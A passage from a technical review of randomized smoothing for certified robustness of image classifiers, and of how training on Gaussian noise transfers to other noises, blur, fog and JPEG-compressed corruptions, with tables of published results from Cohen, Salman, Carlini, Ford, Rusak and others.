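Stronger noise makes the images harder to recognize, but a smaller share of the votes is then enough to certify a given radius. To certify a radius of 0.5, the correct class needs 97.7% of the votes at σ = 0.25, 84.1% at σ = 0.5 and 69.1% at σ = 1. The first two settings certify almost the same number of images. At σ = 1, fewer than half of the images get a correct majority.

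On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues used a ResNet-50 and certified 500 test images, so each figure has a standard error of up to about two points.

| σ | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 19% | 12% |

### The vote compared with a single run

For a linear classifier with two classes, voting does not change the predictions. Gaussian noise is equally likely to push an image toward the decision boundary or away from it, so the majority vote always matches the prediction for the clean image. The nearest error is therefore the same with or without voting, and the certificate gives the exact distance to it.

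With curved boundaries the two can differ completely. Cohen and colleagues give an example with a single input value and σ = 1. The classifier outputs the wrong label between −t and t and the correct label everywhere else. If t is 0.61, noisy copies of zero land in the wrong region 46% of the time. The classifier alone is wrong at zero even without an attack, but the vote is correct at every point. The certificate gives a radius of only 0.1, though no perturbation can change the vote.

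Similarly, thin regions near an image where the classifier is wrong have little effect on the vote, because almost none of the noisy copies fall in them.

The ImageNet results suggest that this difference is large in practice. The noise-trained ResNet-50 from Rusak and colleagues, run once on each image, was 49.0% accurate under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.12. Cohen and colleagues' voting classifier has a certified accuracy of 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, about four times as large. That radius also covers every ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 0.001, since changing all 150,528 values by 0.001 gives an ℓ2 length of 0.39. The single network was only 28.1% accurate under an ℓ∞ attack of that size. But the two groups used different training recipes, so voting may not explain the whole gap. Attacking the same network with and without the vote would be a cleaner test.

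The voting classifier usually withstands perturbations somewhat larger than its certified radius. Cohen and colleagues attacked their ImageNet classifier at σ = 0.25 with a form of PGD adapted to the vote. They fooled it on 17% of the certified images with perturbations of up to 1.5 times the certified radius, and on 53% with perturbations of up to twice the radius. A better attack might raise both figures, so the true margin could be smaller.

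The theorem also applies only to a vote based on exact class probabilities. In practice, a prediction uses perhaps 100 noisy copies, and the classifier abstains when the vote is too close. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can reduce the top class to barely more than half of the votes. The classifier will then rarely return a wrong class, but it may often abstain.

### Adversarial training of the vote

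Plain noise training improves the votes around the clean image and does nothing specific about the votes around its attacked versions. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, combined it with adversarial training. At each step they look for a perturbation η that most lowers the average probability of the correct class over the noise:

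$$\max_{\|\eta\|_2\le\varepsilon} \; -\log \mathbb{E}_\delta\left[\, p_y(x+\eta+\delta) \,\right]$$

They then train the network on noisy copies of the attacked image. They estimate the attack's gradient by averaging over one to eight noise draws, which they keep fixed through all steps.

The logarithm has to be outside the average. If it were inside, a few noisy copies with very low probabilities could dominate the loss, even though they account for only a few votes. Salman and colleagues say that Cohen and colleagues tried putting it inside and found the attacks ineffective. Ordinary adversarial training of the base network also gave noticeably worse certificates, because it does not prepare the network for heavy noise.

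With the same architectures as Cohen and colleagues, this method raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 43% to 58% on CIFAR-10 and from 49% to 56% on ImageNet. At radius 2.0 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rose from 7% to 18%. The certification procedure did not change, so the improvement comes entirely from a better base network. Adversarial training alone does not guarantee robustness, so the guarantee still comes from the certification procedure.

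### A denoiser in place of noise training

The base network may consist of two parts, one that removes the noise and one that classifies the cleaned picture. Then only the denoiser has to learn about noise. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used an existing diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate pictures, and their training consists of recovering clean images from versions of the form

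$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\delta, \qquad \delta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)$$

where α_t falls as the step t rises. Dividing by √α_t gives the image plus Gaussian noise with variance (1 − α_t)/α_t. To vote with a given σ, one picks the step at which this variance equals σ². For example, σ = 0.25 on the usual pixel scale is 0.5 on the diffusion model's scale, which runs from −1 to 1, so the right step has α_t = 0.8. The software multiplies the noisy image by √0.8, runs the denoiser once and passes the result to an ordinary classifier.

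A single denoising pass worked better than the hundreds of small steps used to generate pictures, and it took much less computation. Carlini and colleagues think the repeated steps, each of which adds a little fresh noise, destroy information about the original image and let the denoiser invent details.

The attack that defeated Gu and Rigazio's denoiser is also possible here, but it cannot change the ideal vote within the certified radius, because the certificate covers the denoiser and the classifier together.

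The table shows certified accuracies from Carlini and colleagues, who report the best result for each method among σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. The trained denoiser method, from 2020, is an earlier version of the idea that uses a denoiser made for the purpose.

| Method | CIFAR-10, r = 0.5 | CIFAR-10, r = 1.0 | ImageNet, r = 0.5 | ImageNet, r = 2.0 | ImageNet, r = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDP | 2% | – | 16% | – | – |
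| Noise training (Cohen and colleagues) | 43% | 22% | 49% | 19% | 12% |
| Adversarial training of the vote | 57.6% | 38.3% | 56% | 27% | 20% |
| Trained denoiser, ordinary classifier | 41% | 19% | 33% | – | – |
| Diffusion denoiser, ordinary classifier | 63.0% | 32.1% | 71.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The diffusion denoiser does best at small radii. It also keeps much more accuracy on clean images, with 82.8% at the setting used for radius 0.5 on ImageNet, compared with 67% for plain noise training. At larger radii, which require stronger noise, adversarial training of the vote matches or beats it, probably because the noise leaves too little of the image for a denoiser to restore reliably.

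Some of the diffusion method's gain in this comparison comes from larger models and extra training data. Its ImageNet classifier has 305 million weights and its denoiser 552 million, far more than a ResNet-50, and the classifier was already 88.6% accurate on clean images. However, the method can use such models without retraining them, which is a real advantage. Fine-tuning the CIFAR-10 classifier on denoised images added another 2.5 points at radius 0.5.

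Recent work mostly refines this design. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) shows that the denoiser misestimates the noise, so the classifier receives slightly unusual images. The paper trains the classifier against those errors and claims the best ℓ2 certificates yet on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The classifier therefore benefits from training on the effects of noise even when a strong denoiser processes its inputs first.

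*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) chooses σ separately for each image, to avoid sacrificing accuracy at small radii for accuracy at large ones. It reports strong results at both, with modest extra computation. Choosing σ this way requires an additional proof, because Cohen and colleagues' theorem assumes that the attacker cannot influence σ. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) tests guided denoising on ImageNet with σ between 1 and 2. Combining five denoised versions of each noisy image, instead of using one, raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy.

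### The price of a certificate

Voting lowers accuracy on clean images because the network classifies only noisy copies of them. Rusak and colleagues' noise-trained network kept its full 75% accuracy on ImageNet when run once on each image without added noise. With the same architecture, Cohen and colleagues' voting classifier reached 67% at σ = 0.25 and 44% at σ = 1.

Certification also takes a lot of computation. On a 2018 graphics card, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image. *RRISE* (2026) gives a figure of over 1,500 GPU-hours for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, which agrees with the ImageNet rate. With the diffusion denoiser, processing 100,000 noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image takes about two minutes on a much faster card.

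Predicting a label without certifying it takes less computation. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds, gave the correct label for 65% of the images and abstained on 12%. With 10,000 copies, it took 15 seconds, was correct on 69% and abstained on 1%.

Two of the 2026 papers try to avoid most of the sampling. RRISE trains a second model to estimate the radius of a new image, so certification no longer requires many runs of the network. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* calculates how noise passes through a locally linear version of the network and claims to certify nearly ten times faster. It also reports 76.1% certified accuracy at an ℓ1 radius of 3.0, compared with 29.2% for the best older method it lists. The linear version can miss errors that real noisy copies would expose, so a gain of that size needs to be confirmed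 by ordinary sampling.

The restriction to ℓ2 is harder to remove. Cohen and colleagues proved that for any perturbation longer than R, some classifier with the same vote shares would change its prediction. An ℓ∞ guarantee based on vote shares therefore has to fit inside the ℓ2 ball of radius R. A perturbation that changes all n input values by ε has length ε√n, so the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. At a radius of 1.75, Salman and colleagues report 10% certified accuracy for plain noise training, which is no better than chance, and 24% for their own method.

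On ImageNet, covering the usual ℓ∞ bound of 4/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 6.1. With 100,000 copies, σ would have to be at least 1.6 to certify even one image at that radius. Higher resolution does not help. Doubling an image's width and height allows twice the noise for the same visible content, and so twice the certified ℓ2 radius, but it also doubles √n, and with it the radius required.

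## Training on one noise and testing on another

Randomized smoothing uses the same kind of noise in training and at test time. But nobody controls the noise from a faulty sensor or a dim scene, so robustness to Gaussian noise is much more useful if it carries over to other kinds.

Experiments disagree about whether training on one kind of noise improves accuracy on another. In one, networks did little better than guessing on a kind of noise they had not been trained on. In others, training on Gaussian noise improved accuracy on impulse noise as much as on Gaussian noise. Differences in the strength of the test noise probably explain much of the disagreement.

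### The same noise in training and testing

In the simplest case, the noise in testing has the same type and strength as the noise in training. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, ten times for each setting, and then added noise to every test image. When salt-and-pepper noise affected a fifth of the pixels, a network trained only on clean images was about 25% accurate. Adding the same noise to between 10% and 20% of the training images raised accuracy to about 91%, and adding it to more of them helped little further. Accuracy on clean images stayed at about 91% to 92%.

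Adding Gaussian noise to just 5% of the training images gave a large improvement. But at σ = 0.5, the final accuracy on noisy images was lower than at σ = 0.1 or 0.3.

Salt-and-pepper noise seems much easier to learn than Gaussian noise of the same overall size. Replacing a fifth of the pixels with black or white produces a root-mean-square change of at least 0.22. The larger network that Ford and colleagues trained and tested on weaker Gaussian noise (σ = 0.15) was only 77.5% accurate. Salt-and-pepper noise is probably easier because it leaves four fifths of the pixels unchanged.

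A simple example shows why Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise may need different remedies. The task is to estimate the brightness of one pixel in a flat, mid-grey area from the 3 × 3 block around it. The table gives the root-mean-square error of three rules, for Gaussian noise with σ = 0.22 and for salt-and-pepper noise on a fifth of the pixels.

| Rule | Gaussian noise | Salt-and-pepper noise |
|---|---|---|
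| Average all nine values | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Take the median of the nine | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Keep the central value, or use a neighbour if it is black or white | 0.21 | 0.00 |

The third rule works perfectly on salt-and-pepper noise but is almost useless on Gaussian noise, so a network that learned something like it would fail on Gaussian noise. Averaging is the best of the three rules for Gaussian noise and works equally well on both kinds, so robustness should transfer more easily from Gaussian to salt-and-pepper noise than in the other direction.

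Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues did not test any network on a noise it had not trained on. Their finding that 10% noisy images is enough therefore applies only when the noise is known in advance.

### Near-chance accuracy on unfamiliar noise

Geirhos and colleagues tested transfer directly and found almost none. They trained ResNet-50 networks from random weights to sort photographs from about a fifth of ImageNet into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair. Each network trained for 100 passes on one type of image, such as blurred, rotated or noisy pictures.

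For the noisy types, the software picked one of eight strengths at random for each training image. Uniform noise had a width w between 0 and 0.9, and salt-and-pepper noise replaced between 0% and 95% of the pixels.

The network trained on uniform noise beat the five people who took the same test, who saw each picture for 200 milliseconds. There are no human results for salt-and-pepper noise. The two noises look similar to people, but the network trained on each was close to chance on the other.

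More varied training hardly helped. Geirhos and colleagues trained two more networks for 200 passes on eight of their nine image types, leaving out uniform noise for one and salt-and-pepper noise for the other. Both networks became highly accurate on the eight types used in their training, but their accuracy on the omitted noise was only between 11% and 14%. Guessing would give 6.25%, and a network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

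They also trained networks on an equal mix of uniform noise and one other image type. These networks did better than the single-type networks, including on a few types they had not seen, but they also trained for twice as long. A network trained on uniform noise alone also improved with longer training, so the mixture may explain little of the improvement.

Geirhos and colleagues added both noises to greyscale pictures with 30% contrast, so a change in colour or contrast cannot explain why classifiers trained on one noise fail on the other. They also stored the pictures in a lossless format, which rules out compression damage.

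The rules in the table explain only half of this result. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise may learn to skip black and white pixels, which does not help with uniform noise. But a network trained on uniform noise should learn to average, which should help with salt-and-pepper noise. Its training images also contained many extreme pixels, because at w = 0.9 clipping turned 44.4% of all pixels black or white. Its failure on salt-and-pepper noise suggests that it learned something much more specific to its training noise than averaging.

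### From Gaussian noise to shot, speckle and impulse noise

None of the networks in that study were trained on Gaussian noise. Ford and colleagues took networks that were and tested them on the noises in CIFAR-10-C. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five severities.

| Training | Speckle | Shot | Impulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.8% | 59.3% | 53.3% |
| Gaussian noise, σ up to 0.1 | 91.1% | 91.8% | 81.5% |
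| Gaussian noise, σ up to 0.4 | 84.6% | 84.6% | 84.5% |

Training on Gaussian noise with σ up to 0.1 removed about 80% of the errors on shot noise, 76% on speckle noise and 60% on impulse noise. The improvement was smallest on impulse noise, which differs most from Gaussian noise.

The size of the individual changes may explain the difference. Impulse noise moves a mid-grey value by 0.5. Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1 produces a change that large in fewer than one in a million draws, so the network's training images contained practically no such changes. At σ = 0.4, about a fifth of the values move that far before clipping. The network trained with σ up to 0.4 was better on impulse noise and did equally well on all three noises. Training on such heavy noise probably caused its lower accuracy on speckle and shot noise.

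Rusak and colleagues found even more complete transfer on ImageNet-C. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on different noises and measured its accuracy on the published files, again averaged over five severities.

| Training | Gaussian | Shot | Impulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 29% | 27% | 24% |
| Speckle noise | 55% | 58% | 49% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Gaussian noise, σ from 0.08 to 0.38 | 67% | 65% | 64% |

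Training on Gaussian noise of several strengths raised accuracy by 38 points on Gaussian noise, 38 on shot noise and 40 on impulse noise. The network improved at least as much on the two noises it had not trained on as on Gaussian noise.

Speckle training helped most with shot noise, which, like speckle noise, is stronger in bright areas. It helped least with impulse noise, which can turn black pixels white. Speckle noise leaves black pixels unchanged, so speckle training doesn't expose a network to noise in the darkest areas.

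Training without noise can produce some of these gains. AugMix, which trains on mixtures of rotated, shifted and recoloured versions of each picture, reached 41% on both Gaussian and shot noise and 38% on impulse noise. These scores are still well below those from noise training.

Training on Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 improved robustness to uniform noise about as much as robustness to Gaussian noise. The median length of noise needed to cause an error rose from 39.1 to 74.9 for uniform noise and from 39.0 to 74.8 for Gaussian noise.

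This near-equality is expected given how the network's first layer works. Each unit in that layer computes a weighted sum of 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 pixel values. The sum of many small independent changes is close to normally distributed whether the individual changes are Gaussian or uniform, so later layers receive almost the same disturbance. The argument is weaker for sparse impulse noise because, if it replaces 3% of the values, only four or five of the 147 change, each by a large amount.

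### Why the results disagree

Rusak and colleagues attribute the lack of transfer in the 16-category study to its "vastly higher noise severities". They did not test this explanation by repeating the experiment with weaker noise, but the numbers support it.

Cutting the contrast to 30% compresses all pixel values into the range from 0.35 to 0.65, so noise added afterwards is more than three times as strong relative to the picture. Uniform noise with width w = 0.2 has a standard deviation of 0.115, equivalent to about 0.38 on a picture with normal contrast. That matches the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, and Geirhos and colleagues also used widths of 0.35, 0.6 and 0.9. Their mildest salt-and-pepper noise replaced 10% of the pixels, equivalent to a root-mean-square change of at least 0.53 at normal contrast.

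Strong training noise alone cannot explain the failure. Rusak and colleagues trained at σ = 0.5, which lies between the equivalents of w = 0.2 and w = 0.35, but they tested on weaker noise. Geirhos and colleagues compared all their networks at one intermediate strength of each distortion, so they could have missed transfer that appears only in weaker noise.

Transfer to other kinds of noise does not require fine-tuning or clean training images. Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned their models and kept half of each batch clean, but Ford and colleagues did neither on ImageNet. Noise training still raised their accuracy on impulse noise from 38.0% to 66.4% when they added the test noise in memory.

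The remaining possible explanations are the strength of the test noise, the low contrast, and training on uniform rather than Gaussian noise. The type of training noise seems the least important, because networks respond so similarly to uniform and Gaussian noise. Testing the networks from the 16-category study on weak noise at normal contrast would help settle the question.

### Overfitting to one noise strength

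A network can also fail on the kind of noise it trained on if the strength changes, even when the new noise is weaker.

The geometry of the noise makes this less surprising. Gaussian noise at a given σ has nearly constant length, so adding it to every training image places the training data in a thin shell around each picture. The network is never trained on the clean picture at the center or on anything outside the shell.

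*On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) found that networks overfitted severely to the training σ when Gaussian noise was added to every training image. The experiments used ImageNet-100, a version of ImageNet with 100 classes. Adding noise to only half of the images reduced the overfitting, but the loss still had a local peak at σ = 0.2. A peak at an intermediate strength is plausible because these networks train on clean and heavily noised images but on nothing in between.

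Adversarial training with ℓ2 perturbations did not have this problem. The paper suggests this is because the perturbations were much smaller. On CIFAR-10-C, the best radius for adversarial training was 0.1, while the Gaussian noise had a length of about 2.77 when every image was noisy and 5.54 when half of them were. Adversarial images that close to the originals do not form a separate shell that the network could learn to treat differently.

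The ImageNet-C results from Rusak and colleagues fit this pattern. All the Gaussian noise in the benchmark is weaker than σ = 0.5. A network trained on clean pictures and on noise only at σ = 0.5 scored 58% on it, nine points lower than the network trained on the benchmark's own range of strengths. They still preferred the single strength because it gave better results on corruptions other than noise.

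One remedy is to draw a new noise level σ for each training image, as Ford and colleagues did, so that the network sees some nearly clean images throughout training. Even with an upper limit of 0.8 on σ, their ImageNet network classified 72.4% of clean test images correctly, compared with 75.9% for a network trained without noise.

*Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* combines varied noise strengths with a different loss. The network learns the labels from clean images only. A penalty, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how much its class probabilities differ between a clean image and a noisy copy. For weak noise, a Taylor expansion gives

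$$\mathbb{E}_{\sigma,\delta}\left[\mathrm{KL}\right] \approx \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\,F(x)$$

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the class probabilities are to each pixel value. With two classes, its trace is p(1−p)‖∇z‖², so this is the same gradient penalty that Camuto and colleagues derived for ordinary noise training. To this order, then, the two methods penalize the same thing. Any advantage must come from the weight given to the penalty, the varied strengths or the behaviour in stronger noise.

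The paper reports 4.2% to 18.4% better robustness to unforeseen noise from its method than from adversarial training and several augmentation methods. The tests used versions of the corruption benchmark for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced ImageNet, and the score excludes Gaussian noise because the network had trained on it. The listed baselines include training at a fixed σ but not training at varied σ with an ordinary loss, so the comparison does not show whether varying σ would be enough without the new loss.

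### Compressed noise

Saving a noisy image as a JPEG can undo most of the benefit of training on noise. Ford and colleagues tested their ImageNet networks on images with noise added in memory and on the compressed ImageNet-C files.

| Training | Test images | Gaussian | Shot | Impulse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | In memory | 40.3% | 38.7% | 38.0% |
| Ordinary | JPEG files | 36.6% | 34.3% | 34.7% |
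| Gaussian noise, σ up to 0.4 | In memory | 67.5% | 67.5% | 66.4% |
| Gaussian noise, σ up to 0.4 | JPEG files | 40.3% | 38.8% | 37.7% |

Noise training raised accuracy by 27 to 29 points on uncompressed images held in memory, but by only 3 to 5 points on the compressed files. Compression lowered the accuracy of the ordinarily trained network by about 4 points and that of the noise-trained network by about 28. In one example with the strongest Gaussian noise, the noise-trained network classified the uncompressed picture as a space shuttle with 99% confidence and the compressed version as a submarine with 52% confidence.

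JPEG compression divides a picture into 8 × 8 pixel blocks, describes each block as a sum of fixed patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern. Rounding changes the pixels of a block together, so the noise is no longer independent between pixels, as it was throughout the network's training.

Rusak and colleagues also tested on the JPEG files, but their networks kept large gains there. Accuracy on impulse noise rose from 24% to 57% at σ = 0.5. Their networks differed from those of Ford and colleagues in design, starting weights and the share of clean training images, and any of these could explain the different results.

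This also complicates comparisons between papers, because noise training on ImageNet can appear to work very well or barely at all depending on how the test images were stored. CIFAR-10-C does not have this problem because Hendrycks and Dietterich released it as uncompressed arrays.

### Training on learned worst-case noise

Nobody can train on every possible noise. In adversarial noise training, a method from Rusak and colleagues, a generator instead learns to produce the noise that currently does the most harm to the classifier.

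The generator has four small layers that process each pixel separately, and it starts by producing Gaussian noise. It handles a pixel's red, green and blue values together, so it can brighten or darken all three at once, which independent Gaussian noise rarely does. This makes the learned noise more harmful. It caused an error in the ordinarily trained ResNet-50 at a median length of about 16, compared with 39 for Gaussian noise.

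Training on Gaussian noise roughly doubled the length of learned noise needed to cause an error, from 15.7 to 31.8, the same relative improvement as for Gaussian and uniform noise. Rusak and colleagues trained new generators against each finished network, so the test noise targeted that network's weaknesses. Robustness from Gaussian training therefore carried over even to noise designed to defeat the network, though such noise still caused errors at less than half the length of Gaussian noise.

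Adversarial noise training increased resistance to learned noise much further. It also raised the required length of uniform noise to 137.0, nearly the same as for Gaussian noise.

A single generator can end up producing only one kind of noise, and the classifier might then learn to resist only that kind. To prevent this, Rusak and colleagues started a new generator about three times per pass through the data and reused noise from earlier generators. They describe the restarts as crucial. When they stopped reusing earlier noise, accuracy on ImageNet-C fell from 65% to 59% on Gaussian noise, from 66% to 59% on shot noise and from 64% to 57% on impulse noise. Plain Gaussian training at σ = 0.5 gives almost the same accuracy as these lower figures, so the generators' advantage over Gaussian training seems to depend on training against a variety of noises.

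Much simpler training did as well on the benchmark noises. Training on Gaussian noise with σ drawn from the benchmark's five strengths gave 67%, 65% and 64%. Using those strengths requires knowing the test in advance, while training with the generator does not. Still, the case for learned noise depends mainly on how well it works against noises outside the benchmark.

Rusak and colleagues also let the generator coordinate its changes over areas of 3 × 3 pixels. They cut the length of the noise from 135 to 70 because the coordinated noise was more harmful. The resulting network reached 65% on Gaussian noise and 64% on both shot and impulse noise. They argue that this noise differs enough from the benchmark noises for the result to count as real generalization. That is debatable, since the generator could still produce noise with little coordination.

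Ordinary adversarial training, which attacks each image separately, has much less consistent effects on random noise. In the CIFAR-10-C tests by Ford and colleagues, it raised accuracy from 59.3% to 82.8% on shot noise and from 53.3% to 68.8% on impulse noise. On ImageNet-C, Rusak and colleagues found that it lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 29.3% to 20.5% on Gaussian noise and from 23.8% to 12.4% on impulse noise. The adversarially trained network was also about 15 points less accurate on clean images, which could account for much of the drop.

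### Correlated noise and the limits of transfer

Most of the successful transfers are between kinds of noise that change each pixel independently. Noise can also be correlated, so that neighbouring pixels become brighter or darker together and the picture looks blotchy instead of grainy.

In *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021) compared people and networks on independent and correlated noise. Unlike people, ordinarily trained networks were unusually sensitive to independent noise and less impaired by correlated noise. Training on noisy images brought the networks closer to human performance, and these networks predicted how much noise people could tolerate in individual images.

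Ordinary networks are particularly weak against independent noise, which includes Gaussian, uniform, shot and impulse noise, so there is a lot of room for improvement. If Gaussian training improves performance on all four, it may have repaired that one weakness rather than made the network tolerant of noise in general. Correlated noise disturbs different features of a picture, for reasons related to spatial frequency, so success on independent noise is weak evidence of success on correlated noise. In the JPEG results, even a slight correlation between neighbouring pixels was enough to make one noise-trained network fail.

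The best evidence suggests that robustness from Gaussian training transfers to other independent noise, as long as the picture keeps its normal contrast and the noise is no stronger than in the benchmarks. Training should cover a range of strengths, from nearly clean images to changes large enough to resemble a faulty pixel. Transfer is doubtful when the noise overwhelms the picture, when training used a single strength on every image, or when training covered only salt-and-pepper noise. Anyone relying on transfer should test with noise from the actual camera and in the actual file format, since a simulated version of the same noise can give a very different result.

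## Results on blur, weather and other corruptions

Most damage to real pictures comes from sources other than noise, such as lens blur, fog that lowers contrast, and file formats that discard detail. Training on Gaussian noise also changes a network's accuracy on these pictures. The average change is small compared with the gains on noise, but accuracy rises sharply on some corruptions and falls sharply on others.

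### Mostly losses on CIFAR-10

Ford and colleagues averaged accuracy over 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C. An ordinarily trained network scored 76.3%, one trained on Gaussian noise with σ up to 0.1 scored 81.2%, and one trained with σ up to 0.4 scored 74.7%. Without the three noise corruptions (speckle, shot and impulse), the averages were 80.7%, 79.4% and 72.2%, so noise training lowered accuracy on the other 12 corruptions by 1.3 and 8.5 percentage points.

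The table gives the accuracy on each of the other twelve.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Noise, σ up to 0.1 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 79.6% | +28.5 |
| Pixelation | 74.0% | 89.0% | +15.0 |
| JPEG compression | 77.2% | 90.0% | +12.8 |
| Snow | 83.3% | 87.3% | +4.0 |
| Gaussian blur | 75.3% | 74.2% | −1.1 |
| Brightness | 94.0% | 91.8% | −2.2 |
| Elastic distortion | 84.8% | 82.2% | −2.6 |
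| Zoom blur | 79.9% | 77.2% | −2.7 |
| Defocus blur | 85.5% | 80.0% | −5.5 |
| Motion blur | 81.2% | 71.6% | −9.6 |
| Fog | 90.4% | 71.5% | −18.9 |
| Low contrast | 92.2% | 58.9% | −33.3 |

Noise training helped on only one of the five blurs, glass blur, which imitates frosted glass by swapping nearby pixels as well as blurring them. On the other four, average accuracy fell from 80.5% to 75.8%.

Training on Gaussian noise reduces accuracy on low-contrast images by an amount that depends on how severe the corruption is. Accuracy fell from 94.7% to 90.5% at the mildest level and from 85.7% to 19.4% at the most severe, not far above the 10% expected from guessing.

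Stronger training noise made these losses worse. With σ up to 0.4, average accuracy was 41.5% on low contrast and about 52% on fog. Accuracy on pixelation and JPEG compression was still higher than with ordinary training, at 81.2% and 82.9%.

Adversarial training did better than noise training on these corruptions. The adversarially trained network averaged about 82% accuracy, excluding the noise corruptions, and beat the network trained with σ up to 0.1 on all five blurs. It also lost accuracy on low contrast and fog, where it scored 77.0% and 72.7%.

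### A modest gain on ImageNet

On ImageNet, Ford and colleagues found that training on Gaussian noise improved average accuracy on corruptions even when they excluded all the noise corruptions. They trained Inception v3 with σ up to 0.4 and applied the corruptions in memory. Software problems kept them from running motion blur, snow and frost, and they left Gaussian noise out of the average. Over the remaining eleven corruptions, noise training raised accuracy from 45.0% to 52.6%. When shot and impulse noise are also left out, accuracy rises from 46.4% to 49.4%.

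The largest gains in accuracy were again on glass blur (26.4% to 39.4%), pixelation (42.8% to 51.8%) and JPEG compression (56.2% to 63.6%). Accuracy fell from 60.0% to 54.0% on fog and from 45.2% to 39.0% on low contrast. It rose slightly on defocus blur, zoom blur and elastic distortion, whereas on CIFAR-10 it fell on all three.

The difference between the data sets may come from image size. A network can average away noise over many pixels in a large image and still detect the object's shape, but in an image 32 pixels wide, the same averaging removes much of the shape. Ford and colleagues did not test this, and their two networks also differ in design.

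As with noise, the file format affects the result, but in the opposite direction. On the compressed ImageNet-C files, the losses on fog and low contrast disappeared:

| Corruption | Test images | Ordinary training | Noise, σ up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | In memory | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Fog | JPEG files | 52.4% | 52.3% |
| Low contrast | In memory | 45.2% | 39.0% |
| Low contrast | JPEG files | 35.9% | 35.8% |

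JPEG compression lowered the ordinarily trained network's accuracy on these corruptions by 8 to 9 points, and the noise-trained network's by only 2 to 3. The likely reason is that noise training makes a network more tolerant of JPEG damage, which offsets its weakness on fog and low contrast. Tests on the published, compressed files may therefore not show a loss of accuracy that would appear with uncompressed images.

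### Fine-tuning with strong noise

Rusak and colleagues report a larger gain. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5, keeping half of each batch clean. Accuracy on the twelve non-noise corruptions of ImageNet-C rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, while accuracy on clean images fell only slightly, from 76.1% to 75.9%.

Accuracy rose by about 11 points on glass blur, 10 on pixelation, 9 on JPEG compression and 8 on defocus blur. It stayed the same on brightness and low contrast, and fell by about 2 points on fog. Rusak and colleagues tested on the JPEG files, so they may have missed larger losses on fog and low contrast.

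They also varied the noise strength, and accuracy on the non-noise corruptions was highest at a σ of about 0.5. Drawing σ from the five strengths in ImageNet-C, which average about 0.2, gave only 45.2% on these corruptions but had worked best on noise, so the best setting depends on which corruptions matter. *Increasing the Robustness of DNNs Against Image Corruptions*, a shorter paper by Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), reports an even lower accuracy on the non-noise corruptions, 44.5%, for training on speckle noise.

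Adversarial noise training, in which a generator learns to produce the most harmful noise, added little. Accuracy was 47.7%, or 47.0% when the generator could coordinate its changes across neighbouring pixels. But training on the coordinated noise, which resembles snow, raised accuracy on snow from 35% with plain Gaussian training to 39%.

Training on Gaussian noise sometimes improves accuracy on fog. On MNIST-C, a set of corrupted handwritten digits, Rusak and colleagues found that training with σ = 0.5 raised accuracy on fog from 50% to 91%. Average accuracy on corruptions other than shot and impulse noise rose from about 85% to 91%, and fog accounted for roughly half of that gain.

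Adding other kinds of training images can also reduce the weakness on fog. Rusak and colleagues combined Gaussian noise with stylized images, which are photographs repainted in the style of various paintings. Compared with training on noise alone, accuracy rose from 44% to 57% on fog and from 39% to 53% on low contrast. Average accuracy on the non-noise corruptions rose to about 50%, though it fell by about 6 points on both defocus blur and zoom blur.

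### What explains the different results

Rusak and colleagues describe the earlier effect found by Ford and colleagues as very weak. The two groups used different network designs, shares of clean images and choices of σ. Ford and colleagues also trained from random starting weights, while Rusak and colleagues started from already trained ones.

Rusak and colleagues repeated their training on Inception v3, with σ fixed at 0.4 or 0.5, to remove the difference in design. The table compares each method's change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the same compressed files. The averages are calculated from the published accuracy on each corruption.

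| Test images | Random weights, σ up to 0.4 | Fine-tuned, σ = 0.4 | Fine-tuned, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | −1.7 | +0.9 | +0.7 |
| Three noises | +3.7 | +19.7 | +20.8 |
| Four blurs | +3.8 | +9.1 | +9.9 |
| Eight weather and digital corruptions | +4.1 | +2.8 | +3.2 |
| All twelve non-noise corruptions | +4.0 | +4.9 | +5.4 |

The disagreement remains when both groups use Inception v3, so the network design cannot explain it. The disagreement is mostly about noise, and on the other corruptions the two methods differ by only about one point on average. Fine-tuning helped more with blur, and training from random weights helped slightly more with weather and digital corruptions.

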